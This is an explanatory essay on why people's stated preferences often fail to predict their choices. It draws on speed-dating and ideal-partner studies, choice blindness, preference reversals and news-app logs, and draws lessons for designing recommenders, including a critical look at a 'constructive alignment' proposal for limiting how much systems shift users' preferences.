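Say the average rating that evening is 5. Ana's ratings average 6, so she is a generous rater and gets +1. The ratings that Ben receives average 7, so he is a popular partner and gets +2. From this we would expect Ana to give Ben 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. She gave him 7, so the part that belongs to this particular pair is −1:

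7 = 5 + 1 (rater) + 2 (partner) − 1 (pair)

Ana liked Ben, but slightly less than we would expect from her generosity and his popularity.

A matchmaker choosing a date for Ana can ignore the rater part, because it adds the same amount to everyone she might meet. The partner part affects the ranking, but in the same way for every client. A program that could predict only this part, a person's general popularity, would recommend the same few people to everyone, and most clients would be disappointed. Personal recommendations depend on predicting the pair part.

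In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tried to predict all three, using two groups of students who went speed-dating, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One or two weeks beforehand, each student spent half an hour on a questionnaire about their personality, values, well-being and looks, and what they wanted in a partner. It produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. The students then each had about 12 four-minute dates, and after each date they rated how much they liked the person, how attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes to them.

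The pair part accounted for about a third of the variation in these ratings, the partner part for about a quarter, and the rater part for about an eighth. The rest was measurement error. So there was a lot of pair-specific attraction to predict.

The researchers used random forests, a machine learning method that combines thousands of decision trees. It can find combinations of answers that nobody thought to look for. For example, it could detect that extraverts appeal to people who ask for extraverts, or to people with low self-esteem. The method predicted between 4% and 18% of the rater part and between 7% and 27% of the partner part. Students who rated their own looks highly tended to be popular, and those who expected to be choosy usually were.

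For the pair part, the results ranged from −4.6% to 1.3%. A negative figure means the program would have made smaller errors by ignoring the questionnaires and predicting the same average value for every couple. The researchers also trained the program on the 2005 students and tested it on the 2007 students. Its predictions correlated at 0.26 with the partner part and 0.19 with the rater part. For the pair part, the correlation was −0.06 for men's ratings of women and 0.02 for women's ratings of men.

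Joel and colleagues checked whether they got this result because random forests are bad at this kind of problem. They created artificial data in which attraction did depend on combinations of one person's preferences and the other's traits, and the method found those combinations. They also gave it the impressions that students had recorded straight after each date, and it predicted between 16% and 29% of the part of attraction specific to the pair. The artificial data are the more convincing check, because the best predictor among the impressions was a feeling of chemistry with the date, and asking about chemistry is close to asking about attraction.

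The failure is evidence against ranking partners from a questionnaire, because the program had far more information than Operation Match and wasn't limited to a fixed formula. But it doesn't prove that attraction is unpredictable. The part of attraction specific to a pair could depend on many combinations of traits that each have a tiny effect, and Joel and colleagues acknowledge that finding them might take many thousands of participants.

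The study also provides little evidence about marriage, which was what Com-Pat's clients wanted. A questionnaire might predict who will be happy together after ten years even if it can't predict who will be attracted to each other within four minutes. Testing that would mean questioning people before they met and following them through several relationships, which Joel and colleagues believed nobody had done.

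### Somebody else's ideals

Four minutes may be too short for people to notice the qualities they asked for, since loyalty is harder to judge than good looks. In *Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals*, Sparks, Daly and colleagues (2020) gave people more time and let them name the qualities that mattered most to them in their own words.

To test whether a person's own criteria matter, the researchers had each participant rate a blind date on the qualities they had chosen themselves and on those another participant had chosen. In their example, Faye wants a kind partner and Sonia wants an ambitious one. If Faye likes a man she considers kind, that may simply be because most people like kindness. If people know what they want, Faye's interest should depend more on whether the man is kind than on whether he is ambitious.

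Jehan Sparks and colleagues found that participants were more interested in dates who had the qualities they had asked for, but just as interested in dates who had the qualities somebody else had asked for. A second study, in which people rated acquaintances, friends and partners, found the same. Many people ask for similar things, and this overlap could have hidden a difference. The researchers therefore sorted the 1,011 qualities into 95 categories and tried several ways of excluding the overlaps, but the result stayed the same. Sparks, the lead author, told the magazine Nautilus that people might not have much insight into what drives their romantic desire.

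A dating site could apparently have used Sonia's list of criteria to choose Faye's matches, and they would have been no worse than with Faye's own list. Either list would still help the site avoid people whom hardly anyone likes, but neither would tailor recommendations to the individual.

The blind dates lasted an hour. In *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences*, Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that short meetings probably don't explain the poor results of speed-dating studies. They also cite evidence that ratings after a speed date predict later romantic interest. But an hour is still a short time to judge loyalty, and only 138 people went on the blind dates, so the study could have missed a small effect. The second study is less open to the objection about time, because participants already knew the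 people they were rating.

### The worldwide test

For *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) analysed survey answers from 10,358 people in 43 countries, enough to detect a small effect. Participants completed the survey in 22 languages between February and November 2023. Two-thirds were women, and the average age was 28.5, older than the 19-year-olds often studied. A journal approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, which made it harder for them to choose whichever analysis gave the best result.

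Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, on a scale from 1 to 11. They also rated a real person on the same traits, either their partner or, if they were single, the person they would most like to be with. Finally, they rated six statements about their feelings for that person, including one about being "romantically interested in" them and one calling them "the first person that I would turn to if I had a problem".

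The simplest measure of a match is the correlation between a participant's 35 ideals and the 35 ratings of the real person. It is high if the person is strongest in the traits the participant wants most. This measure predicted feelings well. When the match was better by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), feelings were more positive by 0.37 of a standard deviation.

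But this measure mixes up personal taste with what everyone wants. Participants gave loyalty an average of 10.1 out of 11 and being disorganised or careless an average of 2.8. A loyal, organised partner will therefore seem to match someone's personal ideals, even though almost anyone would want such a partner. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average from each rating. The average for adventurousness was 7.9, so a participant who gave it 10 counts as wanting it 2.1 points more than average. The corrected measure shows whether people who want unusually adventurous partners feel more positive about partners they consider unusually adventurous.

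| Measure of the match | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|
| **Own ideals, uncorrected** | 0.37 |
| **Own ideals, corrected** | 0.19 |
| **Own ideals, corrected, alongside the average person's ideals** | 0.11 |
| **Average person's ideals, alongside own ideals** | 0.34 |

The last two rows come from a single analysis that used both kinds of match to predict feelings. Fitting the average person's ideals mattered about three times as much as fitting the participant's own. Participants' own ideals still had some predictive value, but Eastwick and colleagues estimate that matching on all 35 traits explains only 2% to 4% of the pair part, which in other research makes up more than half of the variation in romantic feelings.

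Even these figures may be too high, because the participants supplied both the ideals and the ratings of the other person. People in love may see more of their ideal in their partner than is there. Eastwick and colleagues expect the effects to shrink if the partners rate themselves, and use 0.10 as a cautious guess for the corrected match.

People in relationships may also change their ideals to fit their partner. To test this, the researchers surveyed another 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart, and recorded their ideals the first time. Among the 189 people who were single at first and then found a partner, the corrected match between their earlier ideals and the new partner had an effect of 0.24, the same as for the 709 who had been with one partner throughout. The 189 had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so they were not simply describing the partner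 they ended up with.

Among the 687 people who were still single, earlier ideals did not predict how they felt about the person they most wanted to be with (the effect was 0.01). This group is the most like a dating service's clients, who fill in a form and later meet people they aren't yet involved with. The researchers can't explain the result. They suggest that rejection may have changed some people's ideals, or that single people see their ideals in someone they're attracted to only if a survey has just reminded them what those ideals were. If the second explanation is right, answering both sets of questions in one sitting produced part of the 0.19 effect among single people in the main survey.

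### Traits that people overrate and underrate

The same data show which traits people care about more than they say. Eastwick and colleagues ranked the 35 traits twice, first by how highly participants rated each one in an ideal partner, and then by how strongly each one predicted participants' feelings about the real person.

| Trait | Rank in stated ideals | Rank as a predictor of feelings |
|---|---|---|
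| **Loyal** | 1 | 2 |
| **Supportive** | 3 | 3 |
| **A good listener** | 5 | 14 |
| **Patient** | 10 | 18 |
| **A good lover** | 12 | 1 |
| **Calm, emotionally stable** | 12 | 20 |
| **Smells good** | 15 | 4 |
| **Attractive** | 16 | 8 |
| **Confident** | 17 | 26 |
| **Sexy** | 19 | 6 |
| **Nice body** | 26 | 16 |

The two rankings mostly agree, and loyalty and support come near the top of both. But people underrated nearly everything to do with physical attraction, and overrated patience, calm, confidence and listening.

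Men and women also differed more in what they said than in how they felt. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd among their ideals and men ranked it 17th, but it was the fifth-best predictor of women's feelings and the sixth-best of men's. Heterosexual women rated earning potential 8.7 out of 11 on average as an ideal and heterosexual men rated it 7.5, but it predicted both groups' feelings about equally (effects of 0.28 and 0.27). A dating site that asked its clients to weight each trait would therefore give men and women different formulas when similar ones might fit them better.

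Copying the right-hand column into a formula would be a mistake, however, since a trait can rank high there either because it causes attraction or because attraction makes people see it. Many of the single participants had presumably never slept with the person they were rating, so they could only guess whether that person was a good lover, and they probably guessed more generously if they were already attracted. The photographs in the experiments by Schoedel and colleagues had the same effect on guesses about attitudes. Participants also rated loyalty and support themselves, so those ratings have the same problem.

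### Why a single trait predicts so little

Dating sites often ask about one trait at a time, so Eastwick and colleagues also tested each trait separately. They checked, for example, whether a partner's sense of humour mattered more to people who had said they wanted a funny partner. The average effect was 0.04. A study would need about 4,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and earlier studies had far fewer.

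Zhao and colleagues argue that we should expect effects of this size even if people do choose according to their stated preferences. If someone judges partners by a weighted sum of 25 traits, a strong preference for one of them, such as humor, has little effect on the total, because a funny person may be below average on many of the others. The same preference would have a large effect if there were only two traits.

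Researchers simulated speed-daters who followed their stated preferences perfectly. When the simulated daters judged partners on two traits, the effect of a stated preference for one of them was 0.21. With 25 traits, it fell to 0.023. Someone who found an effect of 0.023 among real people might conclude that they ignored their own criteria, but the simulated daters produced the same effect while following theirs exactly.

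Zhao and colleagues also had real data on 1,145 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland, who went on three-minute dates between 2014 and 2019. Stated preferences had a detectable effect for four of the nine traits (kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity), and the largest effect was 0.05. This suggests that some earlier studies found nothing because they were too small. However, the students stated their preferences after their dates, so some may have described the person they had just met and liked.

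The range of partners also matters. If everyone at an event is fairly successful, a preference for successful people won't predict whom someone likes. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Norman Li and colleagues, who chose the speed-daters so that each participant met two people who were low on a trait and two who were average. With this wider range, stated preferences for social status (142 participants) and looks (93 participants) predicted attraction. Studies of ordinary speed-dating groups had mostly found no such effect. Stated criteria may therefore help people avoid a bad match without helping them choose among several decent ones.

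One defence of stated preferences is that they predict attraction much better when all the traits are combined. Zhao and colleagues tested four ways of combining them, including the straight-line distance from an ideal and a kind of weighted sum, and all four seemed to predict attraction. They then shuffled the traits, so that a student's preference for intelligence might be paired with their rating of a date's face. If a measure depends on people getting what they asked for, it should stop working after the shuffle. The results suggested that the apparent successes were statistical artefacts.

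This test matters to designers because many formulas that reward good traits will seem to work even if they misuse the client's answers. It would also be a useful check on the worldwide test's corrected figure, because adding the average person's ideals to the analysis removes one source of false matches but may not remove them all. So far, the simulations show that small effects don't prove people ignore their criteria, while the data on real dates give little reason to think that adding up those criteria produces a good personal ranking.

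### Cut-offs before people meet

These studies mostly tested rankings among people who had already passed several cut-offs. The students in Joel and colleagues' study were all at university, single and interested in meeting someone of the opposite sex, and most were within a year or so of 19 or 20. The Queensland students also had to have English as their first language. Data from people of about the same age can't show whether age matters to attraction. Joel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that age, class, culture and religion would help to predict the pair part in a more varied group.

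Religion has the best evidence of any trait, with the largest effect in the worldwide test (0.13, about three times the average). Among the 189 Americans who had found a new partner between the two surveys, its effect was 0.37, although the small sample makes this figure imprecise. People also disagreed about religion more than about any other trait, with ratings that averaged 4.8 out of 11 and varied widely. This makes it a good candidate for a cut-off that each client sets, because it would exclude different people for different clients, whereas a minimum for kindness would exclude much the same people for everyone.

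None of this shows that the cut-offs people choose are the right ones. The Minnesota students who refused to go to the dance with someone of another religion never found out whether they would have liked that person. Their refusal is good evidence that religion predicts who will agree to meet, which matters to any service that wants its clients to turn up, but it is much weaker evidence about who would have liked each other.

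The importance people place on looks when browsing a dating site may not predict how much looks affect their enjoyment of a date. In January 2013 OkCupid launched an app that arranged blind dates, and promoted it by removing every photograph from its site for seven hours. When the photographs came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without them, and those conversations tailed off. Rudder found that women who went on dates through the app enjoyed them about as much however good-looking the man was, and that the results for men were very similar. On the main site, the same women were as judgmental about looks as everyone else.

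Many of the app's users seem to have enjoyed an evening with someone they would have rejected from a photograph. However, having a good time is a lower standard than wanting a second date, and in Minnesota looks did predict how much people liked their partners. A service that learned its cut-offs from users' behaviour on the main site would have prevented those enjoyable dates and had no record of the mistake. To detect such mistakes, it would have to introduce some people who fail each other's cut-offs and ask them afterwards how the date went.

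## Why stated criteria and choices come apart

When a dating service's clients turn down the kind of partners they asked for, the service may have asked the wrong question, misread the answers, or asked about preferences its clients didn't have yet. Psychologists have studied these possibilities mostly with simpler things, such as stockings, jam and small bets. Some of their most famous results now look weaker.

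### Limited insight into one's own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe how they reach a judgement, so they explain it with a plausible theory of what usually causes such judgements.

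If this is right, a stranger with the same theory should explain a person's judgement roughly as well as the person can. Another of their experiments fits this prediction. They gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

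The researchers found the stockings result by accident while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, and admitted that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might work from left to right, switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good, and so end up with the last pair. The pair's position explains her choice, but she is telling the truth if she says she was comparing quality.

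Later experiments suggest that people can give reasons for a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at once in 13% of 354 switches, and the total rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

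Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick on 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket, using jars with a lid at each end and a different jam or tea in each half. Shoppers detected about a third of the switches, and that count includes people who said only that the second taste was stronger or sweeter. At most half noticed a switch between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. The researchers had promised some shoppers the product they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea it lowered detection from 46% to 20%.

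But people may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computer versions of the experiment in which the researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, the 41 participants reported 56% of the switches immediately. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified most of the rest, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened during the unreported switches.

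The results for faces, which the original experiment used, are less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of the switches at once, but later identified only 29% of the rest, and they wrongly picked out an average of two unswitched trials each. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that his own interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still accepted some choices they hadn't made after being told to watch for false ones. Some choice blindness therefore seems real, but the original figure of 26% probably understates how much people notice. That figure is also most informative about choices people hardly care about, and where to live is rarely one of them.

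*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know their own criteria. Participants made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to the choices and compared them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. The average guess among 147 decision scientists for the homes result was 0.44.

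Adam Morris and his colleagues also tested whether strangers could identify a participant's weights as well as the participant could. They paid other people to infer the weights from the participant's choices. The strangers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something that wasn't evident from their choices alone.

This is encouraging for anyone who writes preference rules, but participants reported their weights after making 100 choices, whereas most recommenders ask before the first one. Also, only 40% of participants chose by roughly a full weighted sum, and about half of those choosing homes used a single attribute. If a form makes someone who uses one attribute rate nine, the resulting rule will put weight on eight that they ignore.

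A site can shuffle its results to check whether users misjudge the reasons for their choices. If users keep picking whatever is at the top and saying they liked the price, the site shouldn't raise the weight on price. It can also test whether a user's stated weights predict their choices better than another user's weights do, as Sparks and colleagues did with ideal partners. If they don't, the site could let people make a dozen choices before asking about importance, which would be closer to the conditions in which Morris's participants did well.

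### Reasoning that changes the judgement

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, gave 49 students five strawberry jams to taste and asked some of them to analyse why they liked or disliked each one. According to JoVE's guide to repeating the experiment, trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons.

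Another 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, much as a user does when filling in a recommender's form. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest a different explanation for each task. Someone who has to give reasons will choose ones that are easy to put into words, such as the lumps in a jam, and may then judge the jam by them. Someone who rates many attributes finds something good and something bad about every option, so the options seem more alike. If three courses that would have scored 9, 5 and 2 now score 6, 5 and 4, a small error can change their order.

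The jam study was small and measured agreement with experts rather than enjoyment, so it can't support the general advice to think less. A student who likes very sweet jam isn't wrong to prefer one that the tasters ranked 32nd. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) came closer to measuring enjoyment by letting students take home a poster. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. The researchers acknowledged that changing one's mind after reflection isn't harmful in itself and may even leave people better informed.

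Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed the research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and concluded that psychologists had given unconscious processes too much credit. In an extract from their book *Open Minded*, published by The MIT Press Reader, they argue that difficult decisions require deliberate thought. The two positions can be reconciled, since people may judge jams less well when they have to justify their preferences, but they need to do some arithmetic to compare insurance deductibles.

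A designer who suspects that a long form is distorting users' tastes can randomly assign half of new users to fill it out, have the rest rate a few examples, and ask both groups a month later how much they like what they chose. An easy precaution is to ask users for an overall rating before asking about attributes.

### Preferences formed by the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people can prefer one bet when they choose and the other when they name a price. One of their pairs was:

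- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two pay almost the same:

safe bet: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot when asked how much money each bet is worth to them. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

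Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5, but prefers the safe bet. If the bets are really worth those prices to them, they will pay $5 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell the safe bet for $3.80. They end up with neither bet and $1.20 less. No utility function can represent such preferences, for the same reason that none can represent a cycle.

The usual explanation is that people focus on different things depending on the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the $16 and don't lower it enough to allow for the likely loss. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Careless answers alone would also have produced many reversals in the opposite direction, but those were rare.

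Preference reversal has held up better than the jam effect when skeptics have tested it. Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated it with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result but found that people still reversed their preferences when the bets paid real money.

A hotel site may get one ranking of two offers by asking guests how much they would pay for each, and another by asking them to choose. Suppose one offer includes a 60-euro restaurant voucher and the other a quieter room. Because the voucher is already in euros, guests may name a higher price for that offer even if they would choose the quieter room. The site can check by asking a sample of guests both questions in random order. If the rankings differ, it should use the one from the question that most resembles the real decision,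 which for a hotel is usually a choice between complete offers.

### Flattering and strategic answers

People sometimes know what they want and say something else. In the choice-blindness experiment with colour photographs, ten of the 41 participants never objected to a switch. Nine of them later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it by giving reasons for choices they hadn't made. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. A user may similarly go along when a polished site displays "you love modern design".

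Other people misreport their preferences because it gets them a better result. In the earlier stable matching example, when the men proposed, Carl got Ann and Dan got Beth, although each woman preferred the other man. Suppose Ann falsely says that she would rather stay single than be with Carl. She rejects his proposal, so he proposes to Beth, who drops Dan for him. Dan then proposes to Ann, and both women get their first choice.

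Flattering answers should change with the audience, so a site can look for them by comparing answers that other people will see with answers that only the program uses. Strategic answers should change when the rule does. If a site starts favouring people who have few requirements and half its users suddenly report fewer, their tastes probably haven't changed. Keeping answers private helps reduce flattering ones, but preventing strategic ones requires a rule that doesn't reward lying. Deferred acceptance is such a rule for the side that proposes, since nobody on that side can get a better partner by misreporting their preferences. It doesn't guarantee this for the other side, as Ann's case shows.

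### A trait on a form and a trait in a person

Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other, but his looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him blamed his accent, looks and mannerisms, but the experiment showed that they found these irritating because they disliked him.

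The answer to a form question such as "Do you like foreign accents?" may depend on who is speaking. The same problem affects traits that people name as their own ideals. In 2011 Paul Eastwick, Eli Finkel and Alice Eagly had people read a written profile of a possible partner. Readers were more interested if the traits in it matched their ideals. After they met the person, the match no longer made a difference, apparently because they had reinterpreted the traits to fit that person. For example, confidence that people would admire in someone likeable can seem like arrogance in someone they don't like.

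This would explain some of the weak results in dating studies, and perhaps why religion did better than most other traits. A person's charm can make their accent sound more pleasant, but it doesn't usually change their religion.

Users' complaints may reveal the problem. If users ask for "lively" hotels and then reject them as "noisy", the site has found the trait they named, but they don't like it in that form. Changing the weight on liveliness won't help much. Showing users three lively hotels and asking what is wrong with each, as critiquing systems do, gives the word a definite meaning. Cut-offs are safer for facts, such as price or step-free access, than for impressions.

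### Tastes that change after the rule is stored

A stored rule that was accurate when written can also be out of date a year later. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that preferences change with age, with states such as hunger, and with people's past choices.

Choosing something may make a person like it more, but the classic experiment used to test this has a serious flaw. People rate several things, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews why the chosen item's rating can rise and the rejected one's fall, as they usually do, even if choosing has no effect on taste. Suppose Maria's liking for two prints is really 6.5 and 5.5, and her ratings vary a little from day to day. On Monday she happens to give both a 6. When she has to choose, she will probably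 take the one she likes more. Her later ratings will average 6.5 and 5.5, so a gap appears even though her taste never changed.

Researchers can avoid this by having people choose blindly, so that the choice reveals nothing about their tastes. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which even blind choices made people like what they got more, but only if they believed they had made the choice themselves. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no such change among 44 people, and notes that the effect is small in any case. Choosing may alter tastes slightly, but a new job or baby will change a flat-hunter's preferences far more.

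A site can look for outdated rules by plotting how often users reject its suggestions against the age of their answers. If users with older answers reject more suggestions, the site can repeat each question once its answer is old. This matters most for cut-offs, because if a site hides every flat above the second floor, a user who has stopped minding the stairs never sees those flats and can't reveal the change by choosing one.

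### Three diagnoses

All these causes can produce the same complaint, that a person asked for one thing and chose another. Suppose Nadia tells a flat-finding site that quiet is very important to her. The site hides every flat where midday noise is above 50 decibels. She views two flats that pass, turns both down, and rents a flat a friend told her about, which is above a café.

Nadia may have misreported her preference. She has liked busy streets for years, but her father was paying the deposit and sitting beside her when she filled in the form. Or she may have believed she wanted quiet and been wrong. In both cases, the site needs a better way of asking. It could let her answer in private, or ask about the places where she has been happiest.

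Alternatively, the site may have miscoded a correct answer. Nadia wanted quiet at night, but the site used a midday noise reading, which included noise from the café, which closes at six. Asking her again would produce the same answer and the same bad list, so the designers have to replace the midday reading with a night-time one.

She may also have had no preference to report when she filled in the form. She had always lived with her family and had never had to give up company for quiet. She may have ticked a box because the form required it, and made up her mind only when she visited the flats. If so, neither rewording the question nor measuring noise better would have helped. The site should have treated her answer as provisional, sent her to one quiet flat and one lively flat early on, and then asked how much quiet mattered to her.

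Her final choice can't tell the site which of these happened, but some inexpensive checks can help.

| Check | Misreported | Miscoded | No preference yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Show her the rule in plain words** | She accepts it | She objects to "midday" | She has no firm view |
| **Ask in a different way before any viewings** | Same answer, unless the new question removes the reason for misreporting | Same answer | The answer shifts |
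| **Offer several pairs of flats** | She keeps choosing lively ones | She keeps choosing ones that are quiet at night | Early choices vary, then settle |

These are tendencies, and a real person may fit two columns. Nadia may also have chosen badly. If she regrets the café within a month, the rule was better than her choice.

The explanations are just as hard to tell apart in the research. The daters in Sparks and colleagues' study, whose own ideals worked no better than a stranger's, may have lacked insight or had no settled ideals. Morris's high correlations are also ambiguous, because participants may have started with clear weights and reported them well, or worked them out during the 100 choices and then remembered them. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests a link between the two kinds of result, since people seem most likely to invent reasons when a decision rested on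 weak grounds.

### Constructive alignment

If people often form their preferences while answering and choosing, a program that asks them questions helps shape those preferences. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran base their proposal for AI systems in general, constructive alignment, on this idea. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that all the layers change, and that people construct them partly through interaction. Aligning a system with someone's current preferences would then overlook the system's effect on them.

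Their model keeps track of the state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and the person's beliefs (b). At each step, the system takes an action (a) within a way of presenting things (m), such as the layout of a form. All of these affect what comes next:

(next x, next θ, next b) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution, since nobody can predict exactly how a person will react. Most alignment work treats θ as a fixed target outside the model. Here, the system can change θ and has to estimate it from behaviour and language.

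The system is meant to improve a person's well-being within limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. It shouldn't set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values or make their factual mistakes worse. They should still endorse what happened when they look back. The less certain the estimate of what they want, the more the system should keep their options open. There is also a limit on how far it may shift their preferences from what they would otherwise have become.

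The limit on shifting preferences is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose Nadia gives quiet a weight of 0.6, which would have stayed the same if the site had listed flats by date. Instead, the site puts lively flats at the top, and over three weeks her weight falls to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The gaps from the baseline are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6 and would exceed a total influence budget of 0.5. Kanwal and Tran add a cap that they describe as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each moment. A cap of 0.3 would let the site lower her weight to 0.3 in the first week, although the total budget would still stop it from keeping her there for long.

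A system that helps people form preferences can also steer them. The site that helps Nadia discover what she wants also decides which flats she sees first, and it could pick those that pay the highest commission. She might come to like them sincerely, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem. Experiments offer some support for this worry. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments can come to prefer the option researchers swapped in, at least for the next few seconds. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, got people to reject an outcome they had wanted, and their later preferences changed too. These were small laboratory decisions, so they show that steering is possible but not how far it could go when someone is choosing a home.

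Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable because any list of flats has to have an order. They discuss an earlier proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which would allow a system to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Few actions pass that test, so the system would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran prefer to allow some influence and limit it.

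The limits probably would not hold against a determined operator. The test of looking back uses the person's preferences at the end, so a site that had changed Nadia's mind thoroughly enough would have her endorsement. The limit on shifting preferences is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to choose the baseline. A site that already ranks flats by commission could use its present ranking as the baseline and measure no influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is also a poor standard when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their framework doesn't settle which changes count as improvements. They offer it as a sketch, without setting the sizes of the limits or building a system to test it.

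A recommender with written rules can at least leave evidence of how a user's criteria changed. If the site keeps each dated version of Nadia's weights and a record of the flats it showed her between versions, she can see that her weight on quiet fell from 0.6 to 0.3 during three weeks in which it mostly showed her flats above cafés. She may decide that she learned something about herself from those flats and keep the new weight, or she may set it back to 0.6.

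## Stated interests and behaviour in news, films and social media

Someone who uses a news app may open several articles a day, whereas most people choose a flat once every few years. The app soon has a long record of behaviour to compare with the interests the user ticked when signing up. If someone asks for science but clicks on celebrity news, the designers have to decide whether to follow the stated interest or the clicks.

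### Ticked interests and clicked articles

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of a mobile news app with their clicks, using the app's logs from January to June 2026. For 77.22% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the overlap between stated interests and each user's three most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

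This measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of categories that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one:

overlap = categories on both lists / categories on at least one list

Suppose Omar ticks politics, sport, science and health, and clicks most on politics, followed by crime and celebrities. Only politics is on both lists, and the lists together contain six different categories, so his overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. The overlap is low even though the category he clicks most is one he ticked.

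Both of Park's figures need a baseline. Someone who ticks many popular categories will probably match their top category by chance. When Park paired users with other users' stated interests, the top category still matched for 61.54% of them, and the average overlap was 0.16. People's own answers therefore matched better than other users' answers, but by much less than one would guess from the 77% alone.

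The overlap can be low even when people read what they said they would. If Omar clicked only on politics, sport and science, he would score 3/4 because he had also ticked health. Users with very few clicks also can't cover many interests. Among the 175 users with at least ten clicks, the average overlap rose to 0.31, so a shortage of clicks explains only part of the mismatch.

Clicks also depend on what the app displays. About 65% came through headline sections and only 14% through category pages, where readers choose the subject. Omar may have read about crime because a murder story was at the top of the screen. The log records that he opened the article, but not whether he finished it or was glad he had read it.

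### How young adults explained the gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each had ten coins to divide among news sources. They gave more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they didn't react to the high-quality sources more often in a one-minute mock feed. They also had the chance to explain themselves.

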